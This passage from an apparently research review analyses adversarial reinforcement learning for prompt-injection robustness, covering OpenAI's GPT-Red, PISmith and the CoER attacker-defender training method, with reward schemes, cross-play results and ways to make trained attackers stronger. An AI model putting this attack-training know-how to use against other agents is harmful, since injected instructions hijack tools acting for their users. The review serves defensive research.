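Scarce rewards can also make an attacker stop exploring before it has learned much. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with ordinary GRPO against Meta-SecAlign, the defence that Chen and colleagues later broke. The attacker settled on the few attacks that happened to work, and its average reward stayed near zero. It improved steadily when the researchers rewarded less predictable text while successes were rare and gave those successes more weight. The zeros in the first row of the table above come from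 this improved method, so neither change helps when there are no successes.

OpenAI's history provides some evidence for the cycle. The company trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and GPT-Red still broke every model up to GPT-5.5. Attackers have therefore kept up so far. But OpenAI used more computation for each new attacker, so their success could come from the extra computation rather than a better learning signal. Nobody has reported whether an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 is stronger than GPT-Red.

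### Gaps in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. It compares GPT-5.6 with older models, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5.1 is the safest baseline because it predates the use of earlier attackers, which began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The system card doesn't show how much the latest step added either, because it gives search and function-calling scores for GPT-5.4 (0.697) and Sol (0.910) but not for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for versions released in August, reports only an easier test on which earlier models had already scored 1.000.

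The announcement says GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing general abilities or refusing legitimate requests more often, but gives no figures for this. Yin and colleagues found that Sol completed 75.0% of its users' tasks while under attack. They don't give its score on the same tasks without an attack, so how the defence affects Sol's ability to complete tasks remains unknown.

Results are also missing for some of the attacks GPT-Red learned. It trained on jailbreaks and on injections hidden in images, but the paper reports GPT-5.6's robustness only to other prompt injections. In the system card's separate jailbreak test, Sol does about as well as GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and images, which may be why.

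The paper also reports its results for "GPT-5.6" without specifying which of the three models that means. The announcement gives the 0.05% figure for Sol, so someone who uses Luna because it costs less can't assume the same protection.

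## CoER and its tests against past and future attackers

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), short for co-evolution and refinement, trains an agent, the defender, to complete tasks with tools such as email and online shopping despite prompt injections in what the tools return. The attacker and defender both start from a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. After training the defender, the researchers froze it and kept training the attacker against it, which is the test that OpenAI has not reported for GPT-5.6. They also tested the defender against attackers saved during its training.

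The attacker often gets several chances within one task. After a failed injection, it sees what the defender did next and can adapt its next injection accordingly. A trained attacker succeeded against the untrained defender in 38.75% of cases with this feedback, compared with 29.57% without it.

### Three stages of training

1. The attacker learns from 3,995 successful attacks that two other language models carried out against the untrained defender.
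2. Attacker and defender train together by reinforcement learning.
3. The defender alone trains on 5,760 demonstrations by stronger models, which completed the tasks safely, in most cases while attackers saved from the second stage were attacking them. Programs checked every demonstration for both safety and task completion.

In the second stage, a successful attack earns the attacker 1, and a failed one earns 0.05 if it has the right format. The defender earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds, so refusing everything doesn't pay. About a quarter of the training tasks contain no injection. For the others, the system draws opponents in these proportions:

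| Share | Attacker | Defender | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Current | Current | Both |
| 25% | Past | Current | Defender |
| 25% | Current | Past | Attacker |
| 10% | Fixed template | Current | Defender |

Each side has four slots for past checkpoints. Every 20 updates, the system reselects the checkpoints that fill them, favouring those that have earned high rewards, so the past opponents are a changing selection rather than a full archive.

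### Contrasts between current and past opponents

Because current and past checkpoints meet throughout the run, the training log covers three of the four cells in the smallest cross-play table. Zhang and colleagues turn them into two contrasts. Let S(A, D) be the attack success rate of attacker A against defender D, here the share of successes among episodes that reached an injection point. Then

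$$\text{attacker's contrast} = S(A_{\text{now}}, D_{\text{now}}) - S(A_{\text{past}}, D_{\text{now}})$$

$$\text{defender's contrast} = S(A_{\text{now}}, D_{\text{past}}) - S(A_{\text{now}}, D_{\text{now}})$$

The attacker's and defender's contrasts use opposite orders of subtraction so that a positive number favours the current model in both. From the first third of the run to the last, the attacker's contrast rose from −1.77 to +7.62 percentage points, and the defender's fell from +5.52 to +4.33.

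Only the attacker's contrast can show whether the defender has forgotten an old attack. In the earlier four-cell example, it is +30 points when both sides improved and −30 when the defender forgot the old attack, while the defender's contrast is +30 in both cases. CoER's +7.62 is therefore evidence that the defender had not lost its resistance to the saved attackers. The early −1.77 is small and may only reflect the system's preference for successful checkpoints when filling the four places.

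The slight fall in the defender's contrast doesn't mean the defence got weaker, because later and probably better defenders kept replacing the earlier ones it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues also warn that tasks and opponents varied during the run, so the contrasts can't show what caused the changes.

### A worsening training curve and a better defence

The ordinary training measures all moved against the defender:

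| | First quarter of the run | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, where an injection point was reached | 29.32% | 39.92% |
| Tasks completed safely | 54.26% | 49.23% |
| Attacker's average reward | 0.192 | 0.259 |
| Defender's average reward | 0.302 | 0.186 |

The defender was getting better at resisting a given attack, though a developer who saw only this table might have stopped the run. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defender on 1,187 cases kept out of training, with the same frozen attacker for every defender. That attacker succeeded in 41.31% of cases against the untrained model and in 25.78% after joint training, while safe task completion rose from 39.60% to 54.84%. The attacker trained alongside the defender improved too. Its success rate against the untrained defender rose from 49.55% before joint training to 65.65% after it, counting only episodes that reached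 an injection point. The defender's results in the table fell because it met much harder attacks late in the run.

This argument has a gap because the fixed tests compare the end of training with the start, while the log compares the last quarter with the first. The defender could have made all its gains early and then stopped improving while the attacker continued to improve. The defender's contrast is evidence against this, because in the last third of the run the current defender still resisted better than past ones. Testing a checkpoint from the first quarter against the same frozen attacker would show whether the defender kept improving after that point.

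The same problem affects the choice of checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues chose the jointly trained defender's checkpoint with the highest training reward, at update 430. That reward depends on the current opponents, so a peak may reflect a temporarily weak attacker. Choosing the checkpoint by testing against a fixed panel of saved attackers would be safer.

### Which stage did the work

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each stage. The first two rows are averages over three evaluations.

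| Test | Before training | After joint training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoER's own frozen attacker | 41.31 | 25.78 | 0.22 |
| Four fixed templates | 13.10 | 4.37 | 0.40 |
| One fixed template, more cases | 20.15 | 9.61 | 2.32 |
| InjecAgent, with a phrase telling the agent to override its instructions | 22.69 | 17.35 | 1.97 |
| AgentLAB, with attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.41 | 15.81 | 14.12 |

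In the first row, joint training removed about 16 points and fine-tuning about 26. The final defender did not get there by refusing to work, since it completed 80.47% of tasks without an attack, compared with 77.92% before training. (An older defence in the same comparison let only 2.36% of adaptive attacks through but completed just 7.64% of ordinary tasks.)

It would be wrong to conclude that joint training hardly mattered, because fine-tuning made use of its products. Zhang and colleagues separated the two contributions by fine-tuning from two starting points, on two sets of demonstrations by the same teachers and of the same size:

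| Starting point | Attacks during the demonstrations | Cases broken by one attack | Cases broken by at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Fixed | 15.00% | 23.00% |
| Untrained model | From saved attackers | 5.98% | 11.96% |
| Jointly trained model | Fixed | 9.01% | 15.00% |
| Jointly trained model | From saved attackers | 0.25% | 4.97% |

The first row involves no joint training, yet its rate of 15.00% is well below the 25.78% that joint training achieved alone, so much of the improvement comes from the demonstrations. GLM-5.2 supplied 4,662 of the 5,760 demonstrations, and only 0.42% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it, so the defender was partly copying a model that was already robust. Joint training contributed a better starting point and attackers that led to more useful demonstrations, and both were needed to reach the lowest rate.

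The AgentLAB results suggest the opposite. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could rewrite each failed one once. Joint training produced nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. Fine-tuning prevented only 16 more in 949 cases, a difference small enough to be chance, though it raised safe task completion from 70.39% to 77.13%. The untrained model did about equally badly on AgentLAB and on CoER's own test, so AgentLAB isn't simply a harder test. However, both the attacker and its goals were new to the defender. The near-perfect result in the first row seems to depend partly on the defender having learned from demonstrations made under closely related attackers.

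### Cross-play and the value of past opponents

Zhang and colleagues also played six frozen attackers against six frozen defenders. These are some of the success rates, in per cent of episodes that reached an injection point:

| Attacker | Untrained defender | Jointly trained defender | Defender with more joint training instead of fine-tuning | Final defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.80 | – | – | – |
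| After the first stage | 49.55 | – | – | – |
| After joint training | 65.65 | 29.78 | – | – |
| Range over all six attackers | – | – | 15.10–31.29 | 0.18–0.47 |

In the first column, the attacker improves against a fixed defender, much as GPT-Red's later checkpoints did against saved defenders. The last two columns show that extra joint training was no substitute for fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether past opponents helped by repeating joint training without them, and also with past checkpoints of only one side. The defenders in the next table all faced the same frozen attacker, before any fine-tuning.

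| Past opponents in training | Attack success against this defender | Safe task completion | This run's attacker against the untrained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.48% | 51.73% | 57.40% |
| Past attackers | 27.97% | 52.15% | 58.20% |
| Past defenders | 27.55% | 52.65% | 63.10% |
| Both | 26.37% | 54.09% | 65.65% |

The attacker gained about eight points from past opponents, mostly from facing past defenders. The defender gained about two points, or 25 fewer successful attacks in 1,187 cases. With one training run per row, the defender's gain is too small to be sure of.

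The row that uses only past attackers resembles ARLAS, an earlier method that, according to *AdvSim2Real* (2026), trains the defender against all earlier attacker checkpoints. *AdvSim2Real* keeps old attacks instead of old attackers, which takes less storage, but the old attacks can't adjust to the new defender. This evidence doesn't show a clear advantage for either approach. The table also doesn't measure forgetting, the usual reason for keeping past attackers. Measuring it would require testing the defender trained without past attackers against the early attackers from its own run.

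### Eight attacks instead of one

A real attacker can try again. Zhang and colleagues took four saved attackers, let each attack every case twice, and counted a case as broken if any attempt so far had succeeded:

| Attempts per case | Cases broken, of 1,187 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 15 | 1.26% |
| 4 | 37 | 3.12% |
| 8 | 59 | 4.97% |

Repetition alone can't explain the rise, because eight attempts that each broke three cases, as the first did, could have broken at most 24. The seven later attempts must have broken at least eight cases each on average, so the 0.25% came from an unusually weak first attempt. The total number of broken cases was still rising at the end, though more slowly.

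Testing with a single attempt also exaggerates the differences between defenders. The model that learned from demonstrations under fixed attacks, without joint training, lost 59 times as many cases as CoER when the attacker had one attempt per case, but fewer than five times as many when it had eight.

Letting a frozen attacker inject more times within one attempt barely raised CoER's failure rate, which was 0.00% with one injection and 0.08% with no limit. The untrained model's rate rose from 28.56% to 42.12%. Trying again with a different attacker was much more effective than letting the same attacker keep injecting.

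All four attackers came from the group that had attacked the teachers during the demonstrations, so the 4.97% applies only to past attackers. Attackers from outside that group could do better.

### A new attacker against the finished defender

For the best-response test, Zhang and colleagues froze the final defender and kept training the attacker from update 200 of the joint run. They tested the attacker's checkpoints on the same 1,187 cases. Among episodes that reached an injection point, the attacker's success rate was 0.36% at the start, peaked at 0.59% at update 230, and stayed between 0.19% and 0.35% from update 240 to update 270.

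The peak consists of seven successful attacks, and 0.36% corresponds to about four. If the true rate had stayed at 0.36% and the experimenters had tested seven checkpoints, one every ten updates, at least one checkpoint would have reached seven successes by luck about two times in three. The curve is therefore not evidence that the attacker learned anything.

This could mean that the defence has few weaknesses, or that the attacker had too few successes to learn from, which is disengagement on the attacker's side. CoER trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which scores an attempt against a second network's prediction of the reward, not against other attempts in a group. One success in a batch is enough for a useful update, but a batch of correctly formatted failures, each earning a reward of 0.05, contains almost nothing to learn from. If the test used batches of 128 episodes, as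 joint training did, and attacks succeeded 0.36% of the time, about 63% of the batches would contain no success.

A starting success rate this low is hard to interpret. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained could learn when it started with a 1.9% success rate but not when it started with no successes. CoER's attacker started between those two rates.

### Separating a strong defence from a starved attacker

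Poor attacker training has caused a flat curve before. In the PISmith experiments, Yin and colleagues made two changes to ordinary GRPO that together raised the attacker's average success rate over 13 benchmarks from 5% to 87% against the same defence. Giving extra weight to rare successes alone gave 9%, and adding a bonus for less predictable text alone gave 57%, so exploration was the larger obstacle. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary, which also requires some mixed results.

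A denser reward, such as the one in *Learning to Inject* that compares each attack with the best so far, would let the attacker learn from its failures. With that reward, an attacker broke a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign in 21.88% of cases, while ready-made templates failed completely. But a judge model, not the defender, makes the comparison, so the attacker may learn to write attacks that only look promising. CoER could avoid this to some extent. Its programs already check which tools the defender used and with what arguments, so they could give partial credit to an attack that triggered the first of several forbidden actions. If the partial scores rose and complete successes followed, the earlier flat line came from the sparser reward. If even the partial scores stayed at zero, there would be better evidence that the defence is strong.

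Starting from a different attacker could also change the result. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, Yin and colleagues' untrained attacker broke 0.2% of cases within ten attempts. An attacker trained only on other models broke 35.5%, and 82.3% after further training against Muse Spark. Zhang and colleagues continued from a single checkpoint, which shared the defender's base model, and they acknowledge that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses that theirs misses. On AgentLAB, GPT-5.4's attacks broke the final defender in 134 of 949 cases (14.12%), so an attacker that first learned from those successes might succeed often enough at the start to improve. Running GPT-5.4 on CoER's 1,187 cases would also show how much of the difference between 0.22% and 14.12% comes from the attacker and how much from the tasks.

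Human attackers would be a further test, because they can reuse tricks from other systems and keep trying without a first success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers, some of them human, broke 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Zhang and colleagues report no human attacks on CoER.
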